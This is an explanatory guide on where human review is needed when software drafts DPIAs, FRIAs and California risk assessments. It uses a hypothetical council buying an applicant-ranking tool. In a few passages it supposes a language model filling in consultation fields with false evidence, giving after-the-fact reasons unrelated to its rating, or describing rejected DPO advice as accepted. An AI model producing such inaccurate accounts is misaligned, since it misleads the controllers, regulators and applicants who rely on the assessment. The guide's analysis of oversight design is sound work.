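# Where to require human review when privacy and compliance assessments of AI systems are automated

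## Assessments of AI systems, the people who answer for them, and what a review threshold is

An assessment of an AI system is a documented examination of whether the system complies with the law and what risks it poses to people. An organisation makes the assessment before using the system and updates it afterwards. Much of the work is reading documents, filling in forms and writing explanations. Organisations increasingly give this work to software, including language models, which can sort new projects by risk, draft the text and add evidence from earlier assessments. Some of the output can be used as it is, but a person must first check any output that commits the organisation to a legal position or exposes people to harm. A review threshold is the rule that determines when an automated output must go to a named person before it takes effect.

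### The DPIA, the PIA and the FRIA

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a wider term. US federal agencies must carry out a PIA under the E-Government Act of 2002 before they buy or build systems that handle information about identifiable people. The French data protection authority, CNIL, also uses the term for the GDPR's assessment in *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*. The EU's AI Act adds the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which public bodies, providers of public services and some lenders and insurers must carry out before they deploy certain high-risk AI systems (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free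 tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). That duty starts on 2 December 2027. National Law Review reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 for AI used in employment, among other fields.

The two EU assessments cover much of the same ground. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) finds that both require the purposes, the data, the people affected, the risks to rights and the safeguards. A DPIA must also state a legal basis, the ground in Article 6 of the GDPR that makes the processing lawful. A FRIA needs details of the system's origin, training data and planned changes, which a DPIA includes only where they involve personal data. The paper also reports that 22 of the 25 high-risk conditions in Annex III of the AI Act require a DPIA as well, and that the other three may. Some organisations will therefore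 do both assessments at once, and DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines them in a single 64-page form.

Regulators have begun to automate assessment forms. In October 2026 APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, released a free program that leads an organisation through a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and recalculates the risk after safeguards. APDCAT warns that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization" and that the organisation remains responsible for analysing them. The European Commission also plans an automated version of its own FRIA template, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft template is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

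### A city council and a hiring tool

In a hypothetical case, a city council in an EU member state wants to buy an AI tool that reads job applications, scores them and shows recruiters the applicants ranked by score. The vendor's offer includes a report on the tool's security and a DPIA that another council made for the same product. The city council has assessment software, built on a language model, that can draft a complete assessment in minutes from the vendor's two documents and a short form from the human resources department.

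The council needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, a note by the law firm Hayes Solicitors, lists technology that screens job candidates among the projects that require one. As a public body using AI in employment, the council will also need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) once that duty applies. The draft will look finished, and much of it may be right, but nobody at the council yet knows whether the other council used the same version of the tool, collected the same data from applicants or let its recruiters see the lowest-ranked applicants.

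This case involves two automated systems, and people have to check both. The ranking tool produces outputs about applicants. A recruiter who can disregard a ranking exercises human oversight of the AI system, which falls under the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR on automated decisions. The drafting software produces outputs about the ranking tool, and a review threshold applies only to these. Recruiters exercise oversight whenever the council fills a post, while the assessment is reviewed once for each version of the document. The assessment has to describe the recruiters' oversight as a safeguard, so if the draft states that a recruiter checks every ranking, the reviewer has to find out whether that is true.

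### Who does the work and who answers for it

A controller is an organisation, so people have to act for it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Impact Assessments* allows the controller to delegate the assessment to someone inside or outside the organisation, but the controller stays accountable for it. It says that people who know the project, normally the project team, should drive the work. The data protection officer (DPO), whom public bodies such as the council must appoint, advises the controller and monitors compliance but does not take the decision. The regulator's sample form has a line for the name of whoever accepts or overrules the DPO's advice, and anyone who overrules it must give reasons.

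Practice can depart from this. CEDPO, a confederation of DPO associations, warned in its *EDPB DPIA Consultation Response* (2026) of the misconception that the DPO alone produces the DPIA. Drafting software could make the problem worse, because a DPO who runs it ends up preparing the text on which they are supposed to give independent advice.

The approving executive decides on the controller's behalf. Regulators differ on how formal this approval has to be. In the Irish regulator's view, a DPIA does not necessarily need a formal sign-off, though an organisation may want one, particularly if the DPIA recommends accepting significant risks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, is stricter. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) requires a responsible official, such as a managing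 director or chief executive, to formally approve the DPIA as complete. However, the template is optional and controllers may choose their own method, according to the EDPB's announcement of it, *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The stricter practice is preferable where software writes the draft, because without a recorded approval it is hard to show afterwards that a person made the decision.

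The EDPB suggests recording the roles in a RACI matrix, a table of who is responsible for doing the work, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. The council's human resources project team does the work, and the chief executive is accountable for it. The team consults the DPO and informs the IT department. The drafting software does not belong in the table because it cannot be held responsible for its part of the work.

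### Eight steps and three kinds of work

Guides divide an assessment differently. The Irish regulator counts six steps, while Pandit and Rintamäki describe a FRIA as five stages, from deciding whether the organisation needs one to notifying the authority. A division into eight steps is convenient for deciding where to require human review. Each step consists mainly of finding facts, applying a rule to them, or making a judgement.

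| Step | What happens | The council's case | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The project team registers the project and its purpose | Human resources wants software to rank applicants | Finding facts |
| Triage | The organisation sorts the project by risk and decides how much assessment and review it gets | The tool scores people, so the project gets a full DPIA | Applying a rule |
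| Description | The team sets out the data, the people affected and the path of the data from collection to deletion | Applications go in, scores come out, recruiters see both | Finding facts |
| Evidence | The team collects documents and test results that support the description | The vendor's security report and the other council's DPIA | Finding facts |
| Legal basis | The organisation names a ground in Article 6 of the GDPR for each purpose | One ground for ranking applicants, perhaps another if the vendor wants the data to improve its product | Applying a rule that has a judgement inside it |
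| Risk rating | The team estimates how likely and how severe each harm is | A good applicant ranks low because of a career break | Making a judgement |
| Safeguards | The team chooses measures and estimates the residual risk, which remains after them | Recruiters also read some low-ranked applications | Making a judgement |
| Approval | An executive decides whether the project may proceed | The chief executive approves, refuses or sets conditions | Making a judgement |

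A question of fact has an answer outside the assessment, and a reviewer can check the draft against it. Software answers such questions well when the answer is in a document it can read. It can find a retention period in a contract in seconds, and the reviewer can open the contract at the same clause. Problems arise when no document contains the answer, or when the document describes a different organisation. In the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), the controller marks each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or implemented. According to the explainer, the last box is for measures that operate in the live environment, "not just on paper". A language model that has only the vendor's documents has no basis for ticking that box. Other facts are missing because nobody thought to write them down. The Irish regulator gives the example of a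 psychometric test, which turns a person's answers into a profile, a new type of personal data. The council's tool similarly turns applications into scores, so a description that covers only the applications is incomplete.

When a task only requires applying a rule to facts, a program does it the same way every time and can hold more rules than a person can. In earlier work cited by Pandit and Rintamäki, researchers counted 94 conditions under which the GDPR, EU guidance or a national list can require a DPIA. For deciding whether an organisation needs a FRIA, Pandit and Rintamäki describe tools that range from a plain checklist to a fully automated yes or no. Any errors in the facts that people or other programs supply carry over into the tool's answer. Many legal rules also contain a term that needs interpretation. Large-scale processing of health data always requires a DPIA, but the GDPR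 does not define "large scale", as the Data Protection Commission points out. Choosing a legal basis also requires interpretation. The EDPB's form reduces the choice to six boxes, but five of the six grounds apply only if the processing is "necessary" for some purpose, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a council needs a machine to rank its applicants.

Judgements differ from both in that two competent people with the same facts can reach different results. This means there is no agreed result to test the software against, and someone has to answer for the choice. Better models help with the first difficulty, and a language model may well set out the arguments on proportionality more carefully than a hurried official. But however good the model is, the council will still have to answer to the regulator and the rejected applicants when they complain.

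Risk rating is the step where judgement is most easily mistaken for calculation. The usual formula, described in the EDPB's explainer, is risk = likelihood × severity, often on scales of two to five levels. The multiplication follows a fixed rule and needs no reviewer, but a person or a model must first choose the two levels. On a four-level scale, an improbable but very severe harm (1 × 4) scores the same as a somewhat likelier, mild one (2 × 2), although the EDPB notes that very high severity can make a risk unacceptable however rarely the event occurs. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. No method can correct for ratings that are too low. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026)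 notes that FC Barcelona, the football club, rated 14 of 17 risks low and was still fined under Article 35 of the GDPR, which covers DPIAs.

### The four choices that define a threshold

An organisation defines a review threshold by choosing what triggers the review, who reviews, whether the case waits, and what the reviewer may change.

The trigger can be a risk score above a set value, a defect in the draft such as a claim without a source, or a single fact. A hard trigger is a fact, such as the use of health data, that sends a case to a person whatever its risk score. Hard triggers help because several reassuring answers can outweigh one alarming answer in a score. If the council made any scoring of people a hard trigger, its hiring tool would go to a reviewer even if the rest of the project looked harmless.

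The reviewer should be a named person, since a task assigned to a whole department is easily left undone. That person also has to have the knowledge or authority the work requires. A recruitment manager can tell whether the draft correctly describes how recruiters will use the ranking, but may not be able to assess the legal basis. Risk acceptance, the decision to proceed despite the residual risk, requires someone with authority over the project.

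Drafting can pause until the reviewer has finished, or it can continue with only the final approval on hold. Continuing saves time but risks rework. If the other council's DPIA turns out to describe an older version of the tool, for example, the team has to redo every risk rating that relied on it. Either way, the review has to end before the council uses the tool, because the GDPR requires the DPIA before processing begins. A later check is an audit, which may improve the next assessment but comes too late for applicants the council has already ranked based on a faulty one.

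Reviewers' powers range from commenting on an assessment to correcting its text, changing a rating, requiring a further safeguard or stopping the project. The DPO advises, while the approving executive has the widest choice. The EDPB's form lists four outcomes for the executive's decision: rejected, consultation with the supervisory authority, approved, or conditionally approved. A reviewer's powers have to match the error that the review is meant to catch. For example, a reviewer who must look for underrated risks but may edit only the wording can report a wrong rating but not correct it.

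With all four choices made, one of the council's thresholds could require the recruitment manager to check every statement the draft takes from the other council's DPIA against the council's own plans before the draft goes on to risk rating. The manager would be allowed to correct or delete a statement but not to lower a rating.

The choice of trigger also determines how many cases people see. Reviewing every case leaves no gaps in theory, and it suits steps where each output binds the organisation, especially approval. But the volume is high, and a reviewer who has passed forty clean drafts in a row may read the next one less closely. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

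Reviewing only flagged cases saves reviewers' attention for the drafts that seem to need it, but it depends on the flags being accurate. Suppose some applicants mention a disability in their cover letters and the drafting software misses this. It then leaves health data out of the description, which makes the draft wrong and also prevents the hard trigger for health data from sending it to a reviewer.

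Sample review checks randomly chosen cases, including ones that were not flagged. Organisations can use it to estimate how many material errors get past the flags, which they cannot learn from reviewing flagged cases alone. A material error is a mistake that would change an assessment's outcome or the safeguards it requires. Sample review protects few individual cases, because an organisation that checks one in ten of its unflagged assessments will, on average, review only one in ten of the faulty ones.

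The council can use more than one of these in the same assessment. Its chief executive can personally decide every approval, the recruitment manager can see only the statements that the software has copied from elsewhere, and the DPO can take a quarterly sample of the projects that triage let through without a full assessment.

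## Which decisions the law assigns to people

The GDPR, California's privacy regulations and the EU's AI Act all allow software to draft an assessment, but they differ on who must make the decision that follows. The GDPR assigns that decision to the controller, which may choose who acts on its behalf. California's regulations require an individual with a say in the project to approve the assessment, and require the business to record that individual's name. The AI Act requires a person to sign the vendor's declaration for a high-risk system, but not the customer's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

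### Accountability under the GDPR

Under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, organisations notified regulators of most processing, and regulators checked risky processing before it began. In May 2018 the GDPR replaced this notification system with accountability, as Rijo describes. Controllers now assess their own processing and must be able to show that it is lawful. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles, such as fairness and data minimisation, and for demonstrating that it does so. Article 24 requires the controller to ensure and demonstrate compliance through measures suited to the risks, and to update those measures where necessary.

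When a controller carries out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), Article 35(2) of the GDPR requires it to seek the advice of its data protection officer (DPO), if it has one. Under Article 35(7), the DPIA must describe the processing, the risks and the safeguards, and assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The GDPR does not prescribe a format or specify who must write the assessment. It also obliges processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, to help, so some of the content will often come from outside the organisation.

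On a natural reading of these articles, software may write a DPIA as long as the controller takes the decision and can justify it. Article 35 requires an assessment, and a controller can carry one out by checking a draft, testing its reasoning and then adopting or changing its conclusions, whoever or whatever wrote it. Generating a document about necessity is not enough. If the city council filed its software's draft unread, nobody there would have considered whether the council needs a machine to rank applicants, and it would arguably have no DPIA, however complete the text looked. The same would be true if a consultant had written the draft.

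Justifying the decision is harder when the draft comes from a language model. Suppose the draft rates the risk to applicants with career breaks as low because the vendor tested the tool for this problem. A consultant who wrote that could later explain what they had relied on. A language model can also generate reasons on request, but these may have little to do with how it produced the rating, and a newer version may generate different ones. If a rejected applicant complains and the data protection authority asks about the rating, the council will need the vendor's test results and someone who can explain why they apply to its own applicants. The safest course is for the council to record its reasons when it takes the decision.

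Some parts of a DPIA record the opinions of particular people, which software cannot supply. One is the DPO's advice. Another is the views of the people affected or their representatives, which Article 35(9) requires the controller to seek where appropriate. A language model could fill in both fields convincingly, but the result would be false evidence of consultation. If the council has not asked any applicants for their views, the EDPB's explainer requires it to say why.

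The GDPR requires the controller to decide, but it does not expressly require a human to do so. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, and buying a ranking tool is not such a decision. A council that let its software approve projects would therefore break no explicit rule in the articles on DPIAs, but it would struggle to comply with them. Someone has to receive and weigh the DPO's advice, and Article 38(3) requires the DPO to report directly to the highest level of management. The council would also find it hard to demonstrate compliance if no official could explain why the project went ahead. The case for a human decision under the GDPR is strong, but it rests on inference from these duties.

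The council may soon have to explain its decision. In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that choose to join will examine how employers who use candidate screening tools respect the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, and the related right of access. An authority that investigates a screening tool will probably ask for its DPIA, although the action does not target DPIAs. Failure to carry out a required DPIA can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

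### Why the DPO advises but does not decide

The GDPR weighs against letting the DPO approve DPIAs, even though the DPO often knows more about data protection than anyone else in the organisation. Article 39 gives the DPO an advisory and monitoring role, and Article 38(6) allows other duties only if they do not create a conflict of interests.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what counts as a conflict of interests for a data protection officer (DPO) in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC, an employee of the German company X-FAB, chaired its works council, which represents staff. From June 2015 he was also the DPO of X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries. In December 2017 the companies dismissed him as DPO at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority. FC sued to keep the position, and X-FAB argued that nobody could properly hold both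 posts. Two German courts sided with FC. The Federal Labour Court then asked the CJEU when a conflict of interests exists.

The CJEU answered that the GDPR does not generally ban a DPO from holding other roles. However, a controller may not give the DPO tasks that would lead the DPO to determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the DPO has to review these independently. National courts must decide case by case whether roles conflict, considering the organisation's structure, the applicable rules and any internal policies, so the CJEU left the decision on FC's two posts to the German courts. The CJEU also said that national law may protect DPOs from dismissal without just cause, but may not keep in office a DPO whom a conflict of interests prevents from acting independently.

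The judgment does not discuss who may approve a DPIA, but its test is easy to apply. Approving the council's DPIA means deciding that the council will rank applicants by machine, which is an objective of the processing, and choosing the safeguards, which are part of the method. A DPO who did this would later have to monitor their own decision. A small organisation might argue that its circumstances are different, since the CJEU held only that a conflict "may exist" and required all the facts to be considered. However, it is hard to see which facts would help where the DPO has the final word on whether processing starts.

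The DPO's legal protection is another reason to keep the roles apart. Under Article 38(3), the controller may not instruct the DPO on how to perform their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. This protection suits an adviser who sometimes has to give unwelcome advice, but the organisation answers for its decisions and needs to be able to overrule whoever makes them.

The rule predates 2023. The law firm Matheson's note *Two hats many clashes* traces it to earlier guidance from the EU's data protection authorities and mentions a series of national decisions that reached similar conclusions. The Norwegian authority closely followed the same reasoning when it imposed a fine of 4 million kroner, according to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*.

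Assessment software can give the DPO a deciding role without anyone intending it. Some organisations may set up their workflow so a project goes live once the DPO clicks "approve". Others may ask the DPO to run the drafting tool and settle whatever it leaves open, such as how long to keep rejected applications or whether recruiters see the lowest-ranked ones. Those are choices about the method of processing, so the project team or an executive should make them. The DPO can comment on the draft, point out what is missing and recommend that the council abandon the project. To give that advice weight, the council could make a DPO objection a hard trigger that sends the project to the chief executive for a written answer.

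Advising on which projects need review is part of the DPO's job. But if a review threshold lets some projects start without any further decision, whoever sets it has in effect approved those projects in advance. Management should therefore adopt the threshold, after taking the DPO's advice.

### Approval and outcomes in the EDPB's template

The EDPB's March 2026 template separates the responsible official's formal approval of the DPIA from the decision on the project. Near the start of the form, the controller enters the date on which the official approved the DPIA as complete. At the end, the controller records its decision on the processing. An official can approve a DPIA as complete and still reject the project, because a thorough assessment may show that the risks are too high.

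The EDPB's form has a field for the date of this approval but none for the official's name or position. The explainer mentions a seal and signature only as something the template might include, and it leaves controllers to document their decision-making methods elsewhere. If software enters the approval date automatically, the record will look the same as if a chief executive had read the whole document and entered it. The council should add the approver's name and position to the form, and only the approver should be able to enter the date.

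The form ends with four possible outcomes. The controller can reject the project and abandon the processing, for example because the risks are unacceptable or the processing fails the necessity test. It consults the supervisory authority if it cannot reduce the risks to an acceptable level but still wants to pursue the project. It must also consult if national law requires this for tasks in the public interest, which a public body such as the council needs to check. The controller can approve the processing as planned if the residual risks are acceptable and no such national law applies. If it gives conditional approval, the processing may start only after it has met the conditions it lists.

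Software can help with parts of this decision by searching for a national consultation law and preventing anyone from selecting "approved" until a lawyer has confirmed the result. It can also track conditions that are precise enough. For example, if the chief executive requires the vendor to sign a clause against using applicants' data to improve its product, a program can check whether the signed contract contains it. A condition that recruiters must give low-ranked applications "proper attention" is too vague for a program to check, and probably for a person as well. The official must decide whether the residual risks are acceptable.

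The form makes giving reasons for the outcome optional, which fits poorly with the controller's duty under Article 5(2) to be able to demonstrate compliance. Controllers must discuss whether each risk is acceptable, so a completed form will contain some reasoning. But it may not explain why the benefits of the whole project justify the remaining risks, which is what a rejected applicant or an authority is most likely to want to know. The council's chief executive should fill in the optional field with a few sentences in their own words, because reasons drafted by software would not show that anyone had thought about the decision.

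The form also gives little room for disagreement with the DPO. The controller has to enter the DPO's advice and then "explain how the DPO's advice has been implemented", which assumes that the controller followed it. CEDPO (2026) asked the EDPB to add a field for any decision not to follow the advice and the reasons for it, and to have the form show whether the DPO had reservations and how the controller resolved them. A field for rejected advice would be especially useful when a language model drafts the form, because a model that has to explain how the council implemented the advice may describe a rejected recommendation as accepted.

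The template is still a draft. According to the EDPB's consultation page, comments closed on 9 June 2026 and a final version was to follow. None appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the announcements of the EDPB's September and November plenary meetings report the adoption of other documents. In the meantime, the EDPB encourages organisations to use version 1.0, from March 2026. Once the template is final, national authorities will either adopt it as their only template or make their own compatible with it.

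A common DPIA template may become compulsory. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* describes a pending EU proposal under which the EDPB would write a common template and method for DPIAs and the European Commission would adopt them in a legal act. An organisation that builds its assessment software around the current template should therefore expect to change the fields later.

### Named approvers and sworn attestations in California

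California's regulations are stricter about who takes part in a risk assessment. The state's privacy agency, CPPA (2026), requires businesses to do one before they begin certain kinds of processing, including using automated technology to decide whom to hire. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). They apply to businesses, so they would not cover a city council, even in California, but they could cover a private employer there that bought the same hiring tool.

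A business must include in the assessment the employees whose duties involve the processing. For example, the person who determines how the business will collect the data must give that information to the people who conduct the assessment. Software that drafts an assessment only from the vendor's documents would not meet this requirement. It is less clear whether an employee could take part just by filling in a questionnaire for the software to read, but this may be enough if the questionnaire covers what the employee knows, since the regulation's example is about supplying information.

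The requirements for approval are more exact. The report must state whether the business will begin the processing, who provided the information, when the assessment was reviewed and approved, and the names and positions of the people who reviewed or approved it, though the business may leave out lawyers who gave legal advice. Someone with the authority to participate in deciding whether the processing will start must review and approve the assessment. This excludes approval by software or by a compliance analyst who has no say in the project. The approver does not have to be the chief executive or make the final decision.

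The regulation sets no standard for how closely the approver must read the assessment, so an executive who skims a long automated draft and approves it may well satisfy the wording. The same regulations are much stricter about cybersecurity audits. The auditor must be independent of the business's management and may not have prepared the documents under audit. Audit findings must rest mainly on specific evidence, such as tests and interviews, rather than on management's assertions. The rules on risk assessments have no equivalent requirements, so the same manager could run the project, supply the facts and approve the assessment.

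A member of the business's executive management team must also attest to the CPPA, under penalty of perjury, that the business has conducted the assessments and that the information submitted is true and correct. This executive must be directly responsible for the business's compliance with the risk assessment rules, know enough about the assessment to give accurate information, and have the authority to submit it. The first submission, covering assessments made in 2026 and 2027, is due by 1 April 2028. Later submissions are due by 1 April after any year in which the business made assessments.

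The executive who signs the attestation swears, under penalty of perjury, that the business made the assessments and that the summary it submits is correct, but not that every risk rating in the assessments is sound. The summary gives the number of assessments, the kinds of processing they concerned and the categories of personal information involved. The business submits the assessments themselves only if the agency or the state's attorney general demands them, and it then has 30 calendar days to hand them over.

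Errors in automated drafts can still make the summary false. If the software overlooks health data in several assessments, the submission may leave out that category of sensitive information. Before attesting to totals that software has compiled, an executive should have someone check a sample of the underlying assessments.

After approval, a business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 calendar days of a material change, such as one that makes a safeguard less effective. Software is well suited to tracking these deadlines. The regulation does not specify whether each update needs a new approval, but the business should get one whenever an update raises the assessed risk, because the earlier approver accepted a lower risk.

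### The FRIA and the declaration of conformity under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the council's case, the vendor is the provider and the council is the deployer.

The deployer makes the FRIA. Article 27 requires the FRIA to cover the people affected, the harm they could suffer, how and how often the deployer will use the system, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The deployer may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's, but remains responsible for the FRIA.

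Article 27 does not state who in the organisation must write, approve or sign the FRIA, and it provides for the automated template that the Commission plans. Once a high-risk system is in use, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The council must therefore assign such people to oversee the ranking tool, but the AI Act does not require a particular person to approve the FRIA that describes their work. The council should use the same approval procedure for the FRIA as for its DPIA, especially if it combines the two in one document.

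The provider must also draw up an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. A person must sign the declaration, and Annex V of the Act requires it to give their name and function and state on whose behalf they sign. The Act does not specify how senior the signatory must be or what they must check before signing. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years.

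Assessment software could easily give this declaration too much weight. The declaration covers the system as the vendor designed and documented it, so it is not evidence that the council's recruiters will read low-ranked applications or that the tool suits the council's job applicants. If the draft cites the declaration as proof that a safeguard works, the reviewer has to find out whether the safeguard depends on the vendor or on the council.

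The July 2026 amendment also postponed the declaration. The declaration becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027, the same day as the FRIA, for AI in employment and the other fields listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The later date does not affect the FRIA, which Article 27 requires only for systems in the Annex III fields. If the council starts using the hiring tool in spring 2027, it will need a DPIA from the beginning, but the AI Act will not yet require a FRIA from the council or a signed declaration from the vendor.

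### Requirements for people, documents and open questions

The table lists a task as a person's only if the rule refers to an individual, an official, an employee or the DPO. It lists duties of the organisation as a whole under documentation.

| Rule | What a person must do | What the organisation only has to document | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The DPO, if there is one, advises on the DPIA and monitors it | The processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks and the safeguards | Who or what writes the DPIA, who decides for the controller, and whether that person signs |
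| EDPB template (optional draft) | A responsible official approves the DPIA as complete | The date of approval, the DPO's advice, whether each risk is acceptable, and one of four outcomes | The official's name and signature, the reasons for the outcome, and how to record rejected advice |
| California's risk assessment rules | Employees involved in the processing take part, someone with a say in the project reviews and approves, and an executive attests to the yearly submission | The purpose, the data, the safeguards, the decision whether to start, who supplied information, and the names and positions of reviewers and approvers | Who or what writes the assessment, how closely the approver reads it, and whether the approver is independent of the project |
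| AI Act, FRIA | Nothing specific to the assessment, although competent people must oversee the AI system in use | The planned use, the people affected, the possible harm, human oversight, and the response if harm occurs | Who or what writes the FRIA, and who approves it |
| AI Act, declaration of conformity | Someone signs on the provider's behalf | The system's conformity, and the name and function of the person who signs | How senior that person is, and what they check before signing |

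## Sorting new projects: which may pass without a reviewer

Triage, the sorting of new projects by risk, is the only check that many of them get. If drafting software makes a mistake in a DPIA, a reviewer may still notice it, but nobody looks again at a project that triage has let through. A project should therefore pass without a reviewer only if it matches no hard trigger, its risk score is below a set cut-off, and the project team's answers are complete and consistent. Software can run all three tests, in that order.

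Hard triggers come first because they require human review regardless of the score. The check for missing or contradictory answers comes last, to catch projects that would pass only because their form was incomplete.

### Hard triggers in EU law

Article 35(3) of the GDPR names three kinds of processing that always require a DPIA:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
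- large-scale processing of special categories of data, such as health data, or of data about criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area, such as a street or a shopping centre

These are only examples of high-risk processing. For other cases, organisations can use the nine criteria for recognising high risk in the *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), known as WP248, from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. The criteria are still in use, and the EDPB's 2026 template lists them as tick boxes, next to the cases in Article 35(3) and a box for national law.

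| Criterion in WP248 | Does the council's hiring tool meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring, including profiling and prediction | Yes, it scores applicants |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, if recruiters simply follow the ranking |
| Systematic monitoring | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Probably, because some applicants mention a disability or an illness |
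| Large-scale processing | Depends on the number of applicants, the amount of data, the duration and the area covered |
| Matching or combining datasets in ways people would not expect | Only if the tool adds data from elsewhere, such as social media |
| Vulnerable people | Probably, because an employer has more power than an applicant |
| Innovative technology, or a new use of technology | Arguably, although other employers already use such tools |
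| Processing that can keep people from a right, a service or a contract | Yes, a low rank can cost an applicant the job |

As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two criteria requires a DPIA. The Article 29 Working Party adds that one criterion can be enough, and that more criteria make a high risk more likely. The council's tool clearly meets two and probably several more.

The rule has exceptions even among the guidelines' own examples. A doctor who practises alone meets two criteria by handling sensitive data about vulnerable people, but probably does not need a DPIA. An online shop that chooses adverts for vintage car parts based on what customers have viewed or bought probably does not need one either, and meets only the criterion of evaluation. Software that counts criteria will therefore sometimes flag a project for a DPIA that the law does not require. Under the guidelines, a controller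 may decide against a DPIA for a project that meets the criteria, but it should then document its reasons and record its DPO's views. The guidelines recommend doing a DPIA when the need for one is unclear.

Meeting two criteria therefore works well as a hard trigger for human review. Software can apply this rule, and a person can decide whether the project is an exception. If a project meets only one criterion, that can count heavily towards its risk score instead.

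Vague terms such as "large scale" need more preparation. For example, the council could set its software to treat any project with data on more than 1,000 people as large-scale. That threshold would have no legal force, and the council's lawyers might choose a lower one for health data. But a person would have set it once, openly, and the software would apply it consistently to every project.

The software should also ignore planned safeguards when it counts how many criteria a project meets. Under the guidelines, a project that meets more criteria is more likely to need a DPIA, "regardless of the measures which the controller envisages to adopt". Otherwise the human resources department could avoid a DPIA by promising that recruiters will check every ranking, and nobody would examine that promise.

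### California's six categories

California's rules use a fixed list. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) counts six categories of processing for which a business must carry out a risk assessment under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). In simplified form, they are:

- selling personal information, or sharing it for targeted advertising
- processing sensitive personal information, with an exception for some routine staff administration
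- using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them
- using automated processing to infer traits such as ability or reliability from systematic observation of applicants, students or workers
- using automated processing to infer such traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location
- using personal information to train technology that makes significant decisions, identifies people or recognises their emotions

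One match is enough, so each category can serve as a hard trigger. But the category most relevant to hiring tools depends on how people use the tool. An early version, summarised in the CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations*, covered technology that a person relies on to make a decision. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A private employer could therefore argue that its ranking tool falls outside this category because recruiters analyse each result and have the authority to depart from it. Software cannot confirm that from a questionnaire, so a person should check any answer about human involvement that would switch off a trigger.

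An organisation subject to both laws can merge the lists and treat a match with any item as a hard trigger. It should record which law each trigger comes from, since the two laws require different assessments.

### EU-wide lists in the data omnibus

In the EU, the triggers also vary by country. Each national data protection authority must publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA and may publish a list of exemptions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend the GDPR and other digital laws, which would replace the national lists with EU-wide ones. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR Update* explains that the EDPB would prepare the common rules and the Commission would adopt them. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcome common lists but want the EDPB to approve them as well.

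EU leaders had called for agreement on the bill before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The member states settled their position on 21 October. Negotiations with the Parliament can begin only once it has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. For its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had tabled on the GDPR and electronic privacy. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because of a split in the EPP, its largest political group. The bill now looks set to miss the deadline, and the national lists continue to apply.

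An organisation that automates triage should therefore keep its legal triggers in a separate, dated file that a lawyer can replace without rebuilding the software. An EU-wide list of exemptions would be especially useful, because it would give organisations in every member state the same legal ground for letting some projects through without a DPIA. Triage would still need a person to establish what the processing is, because under the current rules an exemption applies only if the processing falls strictly within its terms.

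### The risk score and the check for gaps

The score is for projects with several moderate risks but no hard trigger. A simple version rates each project from zero to three on four things: how many people it affects, how badly an error could hurt one of them, how much data leaves the organisation, and how new the technology is to the organisation. An AI tool that translates the council's published leaflets on waste collection might get one point for harm, one for newness and none for people or data, for a total of two out of twelve. A tool that drafts replies to residents' emails might get eight. The right cut-off depends on what reviews cost and how much harm errors would do.

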